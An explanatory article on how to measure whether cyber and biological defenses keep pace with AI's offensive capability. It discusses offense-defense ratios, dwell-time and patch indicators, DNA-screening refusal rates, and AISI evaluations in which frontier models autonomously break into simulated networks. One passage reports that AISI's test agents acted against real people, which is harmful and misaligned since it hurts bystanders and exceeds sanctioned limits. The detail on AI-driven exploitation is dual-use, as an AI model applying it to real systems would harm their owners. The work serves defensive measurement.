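# Indicators for comparing defensive adoption with offensive AI capability growth

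## What is being compared, and the ideas needed to compare it

Indicators for comparing defensive adoption with offensive AI capability growth are quantities that people track over time to help judge whether, since 2023, defenses have spread fast enough to offset what artificial intelligence adds to attacks. Nobody can measure this directly. The attacks include break-ins to computer systems, the deliberate release of pathogens, fraud and covert persuasion. The defenses range from software updates to vaccines. The question is not settled. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment of the evidence, describes it as uncertain whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, since many of the same abilities serve both.

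The starting year is 2023 because Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the Ethereum blockchain, published the essay *My techno-optimism* that November. Fortune (2023) described it as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin argued that some technologies make it easier to attack people and others make it easier to protect them, and that builders should speed up the protective ones, especially those that work without a powerful central authority. He called this program d/acc, for defensive acceleration, though the "d" also stands for decentralization, democracy and differential. The program covers physical, biological, cyber and information defense. Physical defense includes resilient infrastructure and missile defense, and biological defense includes clean indoor air, early detection of epidemics and vaccines. Cyber defense deals with cases such as hacking, where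 reasonable people readily agree who the attacker is, while information defense deals with cases such as misinformation, where they often don't. In a restatement, *d/acc* (2025), Buterin gave the aim as shifting the offense-defense balance toward defense without handing more power to central authorities. Finding out whether defense is gaining is a separate task from deciding which technologies favor it, and requires measurements at several points between an invention and its effect.

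### From capability to harm

A single software flaw can illustrate the comparison, because a model can find it, an attacker can exploit it, and a patch (a change to the program) can remove it. The example used here is a flaw that was in the programming language PHP for more than a decade. W3Techs estimates that 69.3% of all websites use PHP, according to IT Brew's *Massive PHP flaw highlights cybersecurity challenges in the AI era*.

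According to UA.News' *AI found a longstanding PHP vulnerability; patch released early*, which relays a TIME report, a researcher at the security company Wiz set an AI agent in early August 2026 to check whether a known weakness in WordPress also worked against Drupal, another system for running websites. Eight hours later the agent reported that it did not, but that it had found a problem in PHP along the way. The researcher first assumed that the model had made a mistake. Another company, Calif, working with OpenAI, separately used AI to find a related flaw, and the two firms worked together on a fix. Details leaked two days before the planned release, so PHP's maintainers released the patch a day early. Calif later mistakenly published a video of its exploit at work. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, recorded thousands of attempts to exploit the flaw before the public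 announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours after it, and eventually millions.

The offensive side has three stages, in order: capability in a test, access, and observed use. Wiz's and Calif's work with their agents shows capability. A capability evaluation, a controlled test of how well an AI system can do tasks useful to an attacker, would show it more systematically. Neither is evidence that any criminal has such a system.

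Access is a matter of who can run the system, at what price and under what restrictions. It is widest for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, so that its developer cannot withdraw it or control its use. But free services can be enough. Otto (2026), in *I’ve never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, describes how he, a reporter with no coding experience, used two free AI models to find a critical flaw in a WordPress plugin in six hours. More than 40,000 sites use the plugin. That is decent evidence about access and much weaker evidence about uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with AI than with the tools they would otherwise use. Measuring uplift takes a comparison group, and Otto is one person who had never tried the task without AI. (Reporters whose six hours turn up nothing are also less likely to publish.)

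Observed use means that attackers have used a capability in practice. Constantin (2026), in *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says*, reports a fairly clear case, in which the attackers' own agents found a zero-day (a software vulnerability that attackers exploit before a patch for it exists) in MONAI Label, a tool for annotating medical images. The PHP case is less clear. Cloudflare's figure of millions counts attempts rather than successful break-ins, and an attacker who copies a leaked exploit needs no AI. AI still contributed to the attack, since the flaw might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years more, but a tally of "attacks that used AI" would probably leave it out.

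Defense has one more step, going from invention to release, installation and then working protection. About 15 people worked on the PHP fix for several weeks, and it was released a day early. Less is recorded about what happened next. Some websites, including government pages and parts of Wikipedia, went offline while their security teams installed the update, but the public counts are of attack attempts. The share of PHP servers running the fixed version a day or a week later would be a much more useful measure of how much protection the patch gave.

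A second flaw, Copy Fail, shows how long installation can lag behind the release of a fix. It lets an ordinary user of a Linux machine take full control of it. According to a notice from UCLA (2026), the Linux security team learned of the flaw on March 23, 2026, and a fix entered the Linux source code on April 1. Public disclosure came on April 29, and a working exploit followed within 24 hours. On April 30, four weeks after the fix and with reports of attacks already arriving, UCLA still described most Linux distributions released since 2017 as affected. On those dates, Copy Fail does not count as a zero-day, even though some administrators were running versions of Linux that had not yet shipped the fix. The known damage was modest. SecurityWeek reported that when the US cybersecurity agency CISA gave federal agencies two weeks to patch, Microsoft had seen only limited exploitation, mainly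 people testing the published exploit.

Companies that install patches slowly are sometimes being careful rather than negligent. Michael Daniel, president of the Cyber Threat Alliance and a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, told AFP (*'Tech debt coming due'*, Khaleej Times, 2026) that most businesses used to test a patch exhaustively before putting it into production, because they had almost no tolerance for breaking their own systems. He thinks they no longer have the time. Even after a patch is installed, the system may still be compromised. An update to PHP closes the hole but does not remove an intruder who came through it the day before, which is why a consultant interviewed by IT Brew urged companies to check their server logs after patching.

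The two chains also interact before either is complete. A patch can reveal the flaw it fixes, and *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) describes an AI framework built to find flaws this way. Releasing a patch therefore protects machines that install it but leaves the rest more exposed. A comparison that counts every released patch as a gain for defense, without considering how long machines go unpatched, can count a release as helping defense when its net effect was to help attackers.

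Both chains end in harm, either done or avoided. Harm done is only partly visible, and even the visible part is ambiguous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a rise in observed attacks could mean that AI is helping attackers or that detection has improved. Harm avoided cannot be observed, because it is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the defense, which can only be estimated.

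### A balance belongs to a setting

The offense-defense balance is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with how hard it is to prevent or limit the attack. The phrase has a definite meaning only in a stated setting, which consists of an attacker, a target and the budget of each. For example, the same PHP exploit threatened both Wikipedia, which could take pages offline while its staff patched, and many small shops whose websites no one had checked in years.

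Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, make the idea exact. They speak of "an" offense-defense balance, which they define relative to an objective, a form of conflict and a set of actors. Let $A$ be what the attacker invests, $D$ what the defender invests, and $F(A,D)$ the degree of success the attacker can expect. Choose a level of success $S^*$ that matters, for instance an even chance of getting in. Their main measure is then

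$$R_{S^*}(D) = \frac{D}{\min\{A : F(A,D) = S^*\}}$$

that is, the defender's spending divided by the least an attacker must spend to reach that level. A higher value means an easier attack. With invented numbers: a firm spends \$1,000,000 a year on security and an attacker needs \$50,000 for an even chance, so the ratio is 20. If AI halves the attacker's cost, the ratio becomes 40. If the firm then uses AI to find and fix its easiest flaws, at no extra expense, and the attacker needs \$50,000 again, the ratio returns to 20, although both sides are more capable than before. (The ratio can also move merely because both sides spend more, which is why it is a function of $D$.) Readers should check which way up a ratio stands. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, put the attacker's cost on top, so their number falls when attack gets easier.

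Rebecca Slayton of Cornell University, in the Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, compares benefit minus cost for each side, not just cost. Her case is Stuxnet, the malicious software that sabotaged Iran's nuclear enrichment machinery. It set the program back by less than three months and probably cost the attackers, the United States and Israel, more than it cost Iran, so defense won on cost alone. But both sides valued the program's fate at far more than they spent, so a determined attacker might well pay again. Slayton concludes that an offense-defense balance makes sense only for specific operations with specific goals between specific adversaries.

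Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, doubts that defining a single balance is feasible or even desirable. Analysts have used the term for the likelihood of conflict, money spent, damage, coercive power and inconvenience, which need not move together. Money spent is itself hard to measure, and Lohn cites estimates of the cost of offensive operations that differ by six orders of magnitude. Lohn instead asks how AI shifts the balance, whatever its present position. This approach is sensible and suits indicators, which show movement better than position. Comparisons still need a specified setting, because AI can shift the balance toward defense for one target and toward offense for another in the same year.

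Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that AI is likely to leave some organizations more exposed even as others improve their defenses. "Leading-edge" organizations, such as the largest technology companies, can quickly turn advances in AI into better defenses and may soon have agents that search their software for flaws before deployment. "Trailing-edge" organizations run old software and have few security staff. Much of their safety so far has come from a shortage of skilled attackers, who had better uses for their time. If AI makes attacks cheap, they lose that protection, and improving the best available defenses does not restore it. This is a forecast based on economics rather than a measurement, but it is a reason to examine trailing-edge organizations separately, since an average over all organizations could improve while their security gets worse.

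### What a number is a number of

Coverage is the share of a stated population that a defense protects. That population is the denominator, the total by which a count is divided to get a share or a rate. Servers exposed to the flaw would be a better denominator for judging the PHP patch than the 69.3% of websites that use PHP, because many websites can sit on one server and some may run a version or configuration that the flaw does not affect. Visits would be better for judging the public's exposure, since a count of websites gives a site with a million daily visitors the same weight as an abandoned blog.

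The numerator also needs checking. Murphy and Stone cite a UK government finding that 32% of British businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks of release. Because this figure counts businesses with a policy, the share of machines updated within two weeks could be lower, if firms don't follow their own rules, or higher, if the machines update automatically.

A rate can also fall because its denominator grows. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports that attackers had exploited only 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026 up to August, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). In the Khaleej Times interview, Daniel put the historical rate at 5 or 6%, more than twenty times as high. Part of the gap is probably due to time, since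 attackers had had only weeks to exploit flaws disclosed in August, and part may be due to differences in what each source counts as exploitation. The denominator also grew, as monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. The lower rate is therefore not good evidence that attackers have lost interest. If disclosures double and attackers exploit two thirds more flaws than before, the exploited share falls by a sixth even though defenders have more attacks to deal with.

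Google counted 127 exploited vulnerabilities in all of 2025, or 10.6 a month, and 141 in the first eight months of 2026, or 17.6 a month, which is the growth of two thirds. A level is where a quantity stands, and a rate of change is how fast it moves. The level of exploitation is still low, at a few flaws in every thousand, but it is rising quickly, so the same data can accurately support an optimistic or a pessimistic reading. Whether defense keeps pace depends on the rates of change on both sides, but harm depends on levels. A country that raises patch coverage from 10% to 20% has doubled it, but 80% of its machines remain open to attackers, who can choose among them.

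Indicators also differ in when they change. A leading indicator changes before the harm it warns of, and a lagging indicator changes afterward. Capability test scores and the typical number of days before a server is patched are leading indicators, while confirmed breaches, insurance claims and financial losses are lagging ones. Leading indicators are less certain because most potential harms never occur. In July, Poireault (2026) reported in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* that attackers had used about 1% of the flaws AI had found, and a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck judged that AI was, for now, helping people discover vulnerabilities more than exploit them. A surge in AI discoveries may therefore be followed by little harm. Lagging indicators can be out of date by the time they are published. A company that lost data through the PHP flaw in October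 2026 might not notice for months, and by the time its loss enters a published total, that total covers attacks made with models that developers have since replaced.

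## Deciding beforehand what would count as defense gaining ground

Google observed 97 zero-days in 2023, over 50% more than in 2022. *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?* (Healey and Jain, 2025) asks whether this means that defenders are doing better or worse. The count alone cannot settle the question. Attackers may have become stronger, defenders may have become better at noticing zero-days, or defenders may have patched old flaws so quickly that attackers had to fall back on new and expensive ones, in which case the rise is good news. Anyone who interprets the number only after seeing it can choose whichever explanation suits them. Analysts can avoid this by writing down beforehand what they expect to see if defense is gaining ground and what they expect if it isn't.

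An observation $E$ is informative to the extent that it is likelier under one explanation than under another. If $G$ means that defense is gaining and $R$ is a rival explanation, the relevant quantity is

$$\frac{P(E \mid G)}{P(E \mid R)}$$

Suppose a rise in zero-days has a 70% chance if defense is gaining and also a 70% chance if attackers are simply getting stronger. The ratio of the two probabilities is 1, so a rise shouldn't change anyone's view of which explanation is right. Suppose also that a fall in the time intruders go unnoticed has an 80% chance under the first explanation and a 40% chance under the second. That ratio is 2, so seeing the fall should double the odds in favor of the first. Nobody knows these probabilities exactly, but even a rough guess made in advance helps to weed out indicators with a ratio close to 1.

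### Healey and Jain's propositions

Jason Healey and Tarang Jain, of Columbia University, define winning as shifting system-wide advantages away from attackers and making the shift last. *Is Defense Winning?* (Healey, Jain and Dab, 2024), a set of slides from the same project, describes a scale. At one end, even advanced defenders struggle to stop basic attacks. At the other, attackers have great difficulty achieving simple goals even against poorly resourced organizations. Winning means moving toward the second end, so defenders can be winning while attackers still have the advantage. The system-wide view is useful for national policy, but it is in tension with Slayton's case against a single overall balance.

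A set of propositions then describes what an observer would see if defenders were gaining, sorted under threat, vulnerability and consequence. In the threat category, attackers would have to switch from easy techniques, such as logging in with stolen passwords, to harder ones. They would have to change techniques often and rebuild servers that defenders keep dismantling. They couldn't reuse the same flaws year after year, so they would need more zero-days and pay more for them. Victims would find intruders sooner, and without a tip from the police. Criminal groups would earn less, trust one another less and struggle to recruit.

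The vulnerability propositions cover only software so far. If defense is gaining ground, flaws should become less severe and harder to exploit, no single type of flaw should dominate, the flaws that attackers use should be newer on average, and less of the critical infrastructure should run on code that its vendor has abandoned. The consequence propositions are that there should be fewer incidents, fewer that hit thousands of victims at once, smaller losses and fewer deaths.

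The project uses data that others already publish. In an email quoted in Schneier's *Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance* (2025), Healey explains that trends matter rather than specifics, and that the project should start with existing reports from companies such as Verizon and Mandiant instead of getting bogged down in collecting data. A trend counts for more when sources with different data report the same direction, because one company's unusual customers are then less likely to explain it. The trend could still be explained by something that affects every source at once. Two reports can also rest on one dataset. The research firm Cyentia's *2025 State of Software Security* (2025) is the same study that the security company Veracode publishes, so the two would count as one source.

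### What they found, and what has changed since

The threat data were encouraging. In investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, the time companies took to detect and eject an intruder fell from more than 400 days in 2011 to about a dozen days. The fall remains after controlling for ransomware, whose operators want the victim to notice eventually. Verizon and SecureWorks also found large falls, and IBM found a much smaller one. Verizon and Mandiant both saw attackers moving to harder techniques, and breaches that depended on tricking a person fell by about 25% in Verizon's data. Zero-days grew from roughly 62% of exploited vulnerabilities in 2020 to 70% in 2023. The price of a complete iPhone break-in that needs no click from the owner rose from \$3 million in 2019 to \$5 million in 2024, according to Healey and colleagues. Healey and Jain also count attackers' faster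 exploitation of newly disclosed flaws as a good sign, though that reading is open to dispute.

Several of these observations would look the same if attackers were getting richer and more skilled, because such attackers would use harder techniques, change them often and bid up the price of zero-days. According to the slides, many of the propositions are ambiguous alone but meaningful when grouped. But grouping helps only if the indicators have different alternative explanations. Detection time is the most useful of the set for that reason, since stronger attackers should stay hidden longer.

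On vulnerability, Healey and Jain found more reason for optimism than they had expected. Veracode scans applications for flaws, including those in the OWASP Top 10, a widely used list of the most critical web application risks. The share of applications free of those flaws rose from 23% in 2010 to 32% in 2020 and 52% in 2025. Cobalt, which companies hire to attack their own systems, reported that the median time to resolve a serious vulnerability fell from 112 days in 2017 to 37, and that the share of findings rated serious fell from 20% to 11%. Both companies' data come mainly from organizations that pay for testing, so they are probably weak evidence about the poorly staffed "trailing-edge" organizations that worry Murphy and Stone.

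Most measures of incidents and losses, however, had risen, and the only available consequence indicator that was clearly falling was insurance payouts for catastrophic incidents. Healey and Jain suggest that better defense drives the weakest attackers out of business and leaves "fewer but fiercer predators". This may be true, but they offer it to explain data they had already seen, and it would fit almost any amount of harm even when threat indicators are good. It needs a separate test, such as whether the number of active groups falls while the damage per group rises.

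The 2025 article was the first of three planned phases. The second is a fuller catalog of indicators, and the third is an annual report with targets, such as cutting the average time to detect an intruder worldwide to under 24 hours. Columbia does not appear to have published either by October 2026. In *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, Healey (2026) now expects defenders to struggle in the near term with tens of thousands of vulnerabilities that AI discovers. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) likewise describes attackers as having the advantage in the near term. These are expert judgments rather than updated indicators, but two of the project's main sources have since published another year of data, Mandiant in *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) and Veracode in *2026 State of Software Security* (2026).

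| Expected if defense is gaining | Published 2025 | Published 2026 | Direction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruders go unnoticed for less time (median) | 11 days | 14 days | Worse | Kutscher |
| More victims detect intruders themselves | 43% | 52% | Better | Kutscher |
| Fewer applications have an OWASP Top 10 flaw | 48% | 50% | Worse | Veracode |
| Fewer applications have a high-severity flaw | 56% | 51% | Better | Veracode |
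| Fewer flaws are both severe and likely to be exploited | 8.3% | 11.3% | Worse | Veracode |

Healey and Jain could quote Veracode as finding that "every measurement" had improved over six years. That is no longer true, although one bad year doesn't cancel a decade of improvement. Their framework has no rule for interpreting a mixed result, because they never specified how large a change, or in how many indicators, would reverse their assessment.

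Healey had identified this problem a year earlier in *Measuring Policy Effectiveness of Cyber Defensibility and Deterrence* (2024). He advises analysts to sketch the curve they expect before they track it, whether that is a sudden drop, a gradual decline, or merely slower growth. His example is "defending forward", the US military's policy of disrupting hostile hackers' operations before they reach American networks. Its supporters promised that it would raise adversaries' costs but did not say which curve they expected, so it is hard to assess whether the policy works.

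The framework also does not measure what AI can do for an attacker. A change in detection time counts the same whether or not AI caused it. Healey and Jain have not yet analyzed particular sectors, hardware or industrial control systems, and they do not cover threats outside cybersecurity.

### A framework for countries

In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) propose a way to assess how well a country would withstand attacks that use AI, including chemical and biological attacks as well as cyberattacks. They do so because developers' risk assessments rely heavily on tests of the models and pay little attention to the places where people will use them. The framework has three categories. Vulnerability covers background conditions that make a society susceptible to harm, such as heavy reliance on digital services or a shortage of hospital beds. Coping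 capacity is what a society can use to respond and recover immediately after a shock, including emergency services, stockpiles of vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests, and how quickly organizations adopt patches. Adaptive capacity covers policies that reduce the risk over the medium and long term, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

A trial of the framework on Australia, using public data, shows how much depends on the choice of indicator. In one survey, 70% of Australian businesses reported taking preventive measures against cyber threats, but only 15% of government entities met the required cybersecurity practices in 2024. The trial uses the number of developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, as a proxy for the number of security professionals, although most developers don't work in security. The framework includes patch adoption as an indicator, but the Australian table has no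 value for it. In biosecurity, an international index gave Australia 50% for its handling of research that could be misused. This score ranked second in the world, even though Australia did not require companies to screen DNA orders before sale.

A high rank can mean that other countries are doing worse. Gandhi and colleagues say their main difficulty was the lack of a baseline. They had neither defined adequate resilience nor collected scores for other countries, so they did not attempt an overall grade. Their assessment also describes a single point in time, and some of its inputs date from 2021, so it can't show whether a country's defenses are improving, let alone improving faster than attackers' tools. Healey and Jain handle time series well, and someone comparing defense with AI capability would need to repeat the country assessment regularly with the same indicators.

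### Choosing an indicator

The gaps in the two frameworks suggest a procedure with four steps, all of them to be completed before looking at new data.

1. Name the threat: who is attacking, what they want, and whom they are attacking.
2. Write the proposition, meaning what you would observe if defense were gaining, and beside it the most plausible rival explanation for the same observation.
3. Pick a source and a denominator, preferably ones that let you tell the two explanations apart.
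4. State which result would change your verdict, and by what date.

The third step is easy to get wrong. Help Net Security's *338 million attack simulations reveal the state of enterprise defense* (2026) reports that in tests by the security firm Picus, companies' defenses blocked 69% of simulated attacker actions, up from 62%, but 37% when the simulated attacker was already inside the network. Picus measured that second figure for the first time in 2026, so there is no earlier result to compare it with. People also change what a number means when they repeat it. Healey's 2026 essay gives 243 days as the average time that organizations take to patch a vulnerability. In Veracode's report, 243 days is the time by which developers have fixed half the flaws in their applications. That figure is a median, and it doesn't measure how long a company takes to install someone else's patch.

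In cybersecurity, for example, if defense is gaining on criminals who use AI to work faster once inside a company's network, victims should notice intruders sooner. But the median time to notice an intruder can also change because the mix of cases changes. Mandiant (2026) mainly attributes the median's recent rise from 11 to 14 days to such a change. It handled more intrusions by adversaries who hide for long periods, and the median for espionage cases was 122 days. The change in mix could account for the whole rise. If criminal intrusions were spread evenly between 0 and 20 days and every espionage case lasted longer, an increase in espionage from 10% to 30% of the caseload would raise the overall median from about 11 days to about 14, even if every company caught criminals as quickly as before.

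The denominator should therefore be the criminal intrusions that Mandiant investigates, counted separately from espionage. A reasonable criterion might count a fall of a fifth in their median dwell time over two years as a gain, if Verizon's data moves the same way, and an equal rise as a loss. A change in the combined median alone would count as neither, so the latest rise should not change the verdict. Even a fall could mislead if attackers need less time than before. Kutscher reports that the median time between one group breaking in and handing access to a second group, often for ransomware, shrank from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Finding intruders on day 8 instead of day 10 helps little if they do their damage on the first day. The share of criminal intrusions that victims stop before any theft or encryption would be a better indicator, if a company with enough cases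 published it.

Biological attacks are too rare for harm statistics to show whether defense is gaining ground, so the indicator has to test the defense directly. The threat here is a person who gets help from AI with making a dangerous virus and orders the DNA from a commercial supplier. If defense is gaining, suppliers will refuse a growing share of dangerous orders. Surveys of suppliers' policies cost little, but they can't establish this, because more companies may say that they screen while their screening misses dangerous sequences or the buyer goes to a company that doesn't screen. Test orders from authorized testers would show whether refusals are actually increasing, provided that the testers sample every supplier willing to ship to the country. The denominator is then the number of dangerous test orders, not the number of suppliers or of all orders, nearly all of which are presumably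 legitimate.

The criterion for deciding that defense has gained ground should account for buyers who try more than once. If suppliers refuse 90% of dangerous orders, a buyer who tries ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once ($1 - 0.9^{10}$), assuming that the attempts are independent and nobody reports the refusals. If they refuse 50%, the chance is 99.9%, and if they refuse 99%, it is about 10%. A rise in refusals from 50% to 90% would look like a large improvement but still leave this buyer more likely than not to get the DNA. The criterion should therefore require suppliers either to refuse close to 99% of dangerous orders or to warn other suppliers when they refuse one.

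## Measuring what AI systems can do for an attacker

Test scores are a poor long-run indicator of AI's offensive ability because models change so quickly. A set of hacking tasks that no model can complete one year may be easy two years later, and once testers switch to a harder set, they can't combine the old and new percentages into a single series. Testers have therefore looked for a unit they can keep using when the tests change. The best developed so far is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate.

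### How to compute a time horizon

Testers first time human experts on a range of tasks, from ones that take minutes to ones that take hours. They then have a model attempt each task several times and record how often it succeeds. Finally they fit a curve of success against the logarithm of task length and read off the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. METR, a research non-profit known for its time horizons in software engineering, uses a logistic curve, which is S-shaped:

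$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta(\log_2 t - \log_2 h)}}$$

Here $P(t)$ is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a human time $t$, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At $t = h$ the exponent is zero and the chance is one half. Setting $P = 0.8$ and solving for $t$ gives the 80% horizon, $h \cdot 2^{-1.39/\beta}$. With invented numbers, a model with a 50% horizon of two hours and a $\beta$ of 0.7 has an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes. Someone who compared one model's 50% horizon with another's 80% horizon could therefore see a fourfold difference between two equally able models. (A horizon also describes how long the task takes a person, not how long the model works on it.)

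Testers usually report growth as a doubling time. If the horizon doubles every $d$ months, it grows by a factor of $2^{12/d}$ in a year. A doubling time of 8 months gives a yearly growth factor of 2.8, and 4.7 months gives 5.9. After two years the factors are 8 and about 34, so an error of a few months in the doubling time matters a great deal for planning defenses.

### The cyber trend

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, often before their release, publishes the main series for cyber tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) uses self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses. In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate for the 80% horizon was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's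 GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend predicted, and AISI says it is unclear whether they mark a new, faster trend. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

The February figure does not depend on any single model. Leaving one out gives a doubling time of 4.1 to 5.0 months, or growth of 5.3 to 7.6 times a year. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software tasks, which supports the estimate because the tasks and testers were different. But three months of new results had cut AISI's own estimate by almost half, so the range of 4.1 to 5.0 months probably understates the uncertainty.

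The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sees a less abrupt change. Its paper *The AI Security Landscape* attributes recent models' performance to long-term trends and cites an early 2025 forecast that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, would rise from about 60% to 87% within a year. The forecast was roughly right. But steady improvement in software engineering doesn't rule out a jump in hacking ability, for which AISI's cyber tasks are more direct evidence.

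Those tasks can no longer measure the best models well. Only six take a human eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five on every attempt, and the sixth as well once AISI lifted its limit on the model's computing budget. Estimating the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time requires some failures. Without them, a horizon of 15 hours fits the data about as well as one of 50. Data on how long the tasks take humans is also limited. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest, and it has few timings for the six longest.

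The budget affects the result. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so that results are comparable over time. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run of 100 million tokens with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about \$85. At that rate, 2.5 million tokens would cost roughly \$2, and attackers can spend more. The series therefore tracks growth under fixed conditions reasonably well, but it is a poor guide to what the best model can do for someone with a few hundred dollars.

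### Attacks on simulated networks

Real break-ins require an attacker to combine many skills over hours or days. AISI tests whether models can do this on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model attacks without human help. The best known, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines. Taking it over involves 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports the first complete takeover. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. A few weeks later, a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and was the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system.

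Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10, and about 26% to 88% for 6 in 10. The improvement between the two versions could therefore be luck, although completing "Cooling Tower" suggests that it wasn't. For GPT-5.5 on "The Last Ones", Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports 2 successes in 10 and AISI's May article reports 3 in 10, a difference that chance could easily explain.

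Neither range had active defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. So AISI spent five months building a harder range, "Zero Energy", with much stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route in. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, while the slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The wrong prediction is informative because AISI made it beforehand. It shows that the people who designed the test, and had tracked these models for three years, underestimated the rate of progress.

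Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, gives the number of runs.

| Simulated network | Model | Attempts | Completed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 10 each, with a tenth of the later budget | 0 | AISI |
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 each at full budget | 0 | AISI |
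| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | 10 each | 0 | AISI |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 10 | 3 | AISI |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 10 | 3 | AISI |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 10 | 6 | AISI |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 10 | 3 | AISI |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 11 | Mathur |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 | 12 | Mathur |

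The break-in time of about five hours that several news reports gave for GPT-6.2 Astra came from its fastest run. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost \$168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), while GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and \$429. The median is a better indicator than the fastest time, which tends to fall as testers make more attempts, even if the model stays the same.

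Some features of the test made the attack easier than it would be in practice. The range had automated protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intruder. AISI had turned off one set of Windows protections because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked patches from September 2026 onward. A setup error also let the models start from a position closer to that of an intruder already inside, though without login credentials. AISI used versions of the models without their cyber safeguards. This is the right choice for measuring capability, but it makes the results weak evidence of what a customer could get the public version to do.

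Other conditions probably lowered the result. The models had no internet access and no human to steer them, and AISI thinks that larger budgets or better supporting software could improve their performance. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reports that AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That fairly describes what the models can do under the conditions of the test, but they might do worse against a real company, which may have people watching its network. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also cautioned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization, according to Help Net Security. But he thought it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some share of UK company networks unaided.

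Zero Energy does not extend the time-horizon series, because AISI does not use its ranges to estimate horizons. Models also went from failure to complete success on it within one generation, so in its current form it can show whether the next model is better only through cost and speed. A suite that models are further from completing is better for tracking change. The security firm Irregular, which worked with OpenAI, tested models on 226 challenges based on real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of them (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%).

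Old material in a test can inflate a model's score. ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, measures whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit. OpenAI reported a perfect score for Astra, according to SecurityWeek. Astra's score fell to 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Astra's training data may have included discussions of the older flaws, or the rebuilt version may simply be harder. The 39% is more relevant to attacks on flaws that nobody has written about, but a model that can exploit old flaws from its training data would still help an attacker who targets companies that haven't patched in years.

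Test conditions also change. Mythos Preview's success rate on AISI's expert-level tasks was 73% in April and 68.6% in the later comparison that Digital Watch describes. The model had probably not become worse, since AISI has revised its tasks over time. AISI now keeps a fixed subset of 70 tasks for historical comparisons, but only eight of them are at expert level. A more serious change came after AISI's agents acted against real people during a cyber test in the summer of 2026. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute then paused its riskiest tests and restricted agents' internet access, which it had originally allowed because attackers have it. The new rules are sensible, but they mean that results from June and November may not be comparable even if the tasks are identical.

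### Uplift in biology and persuasion

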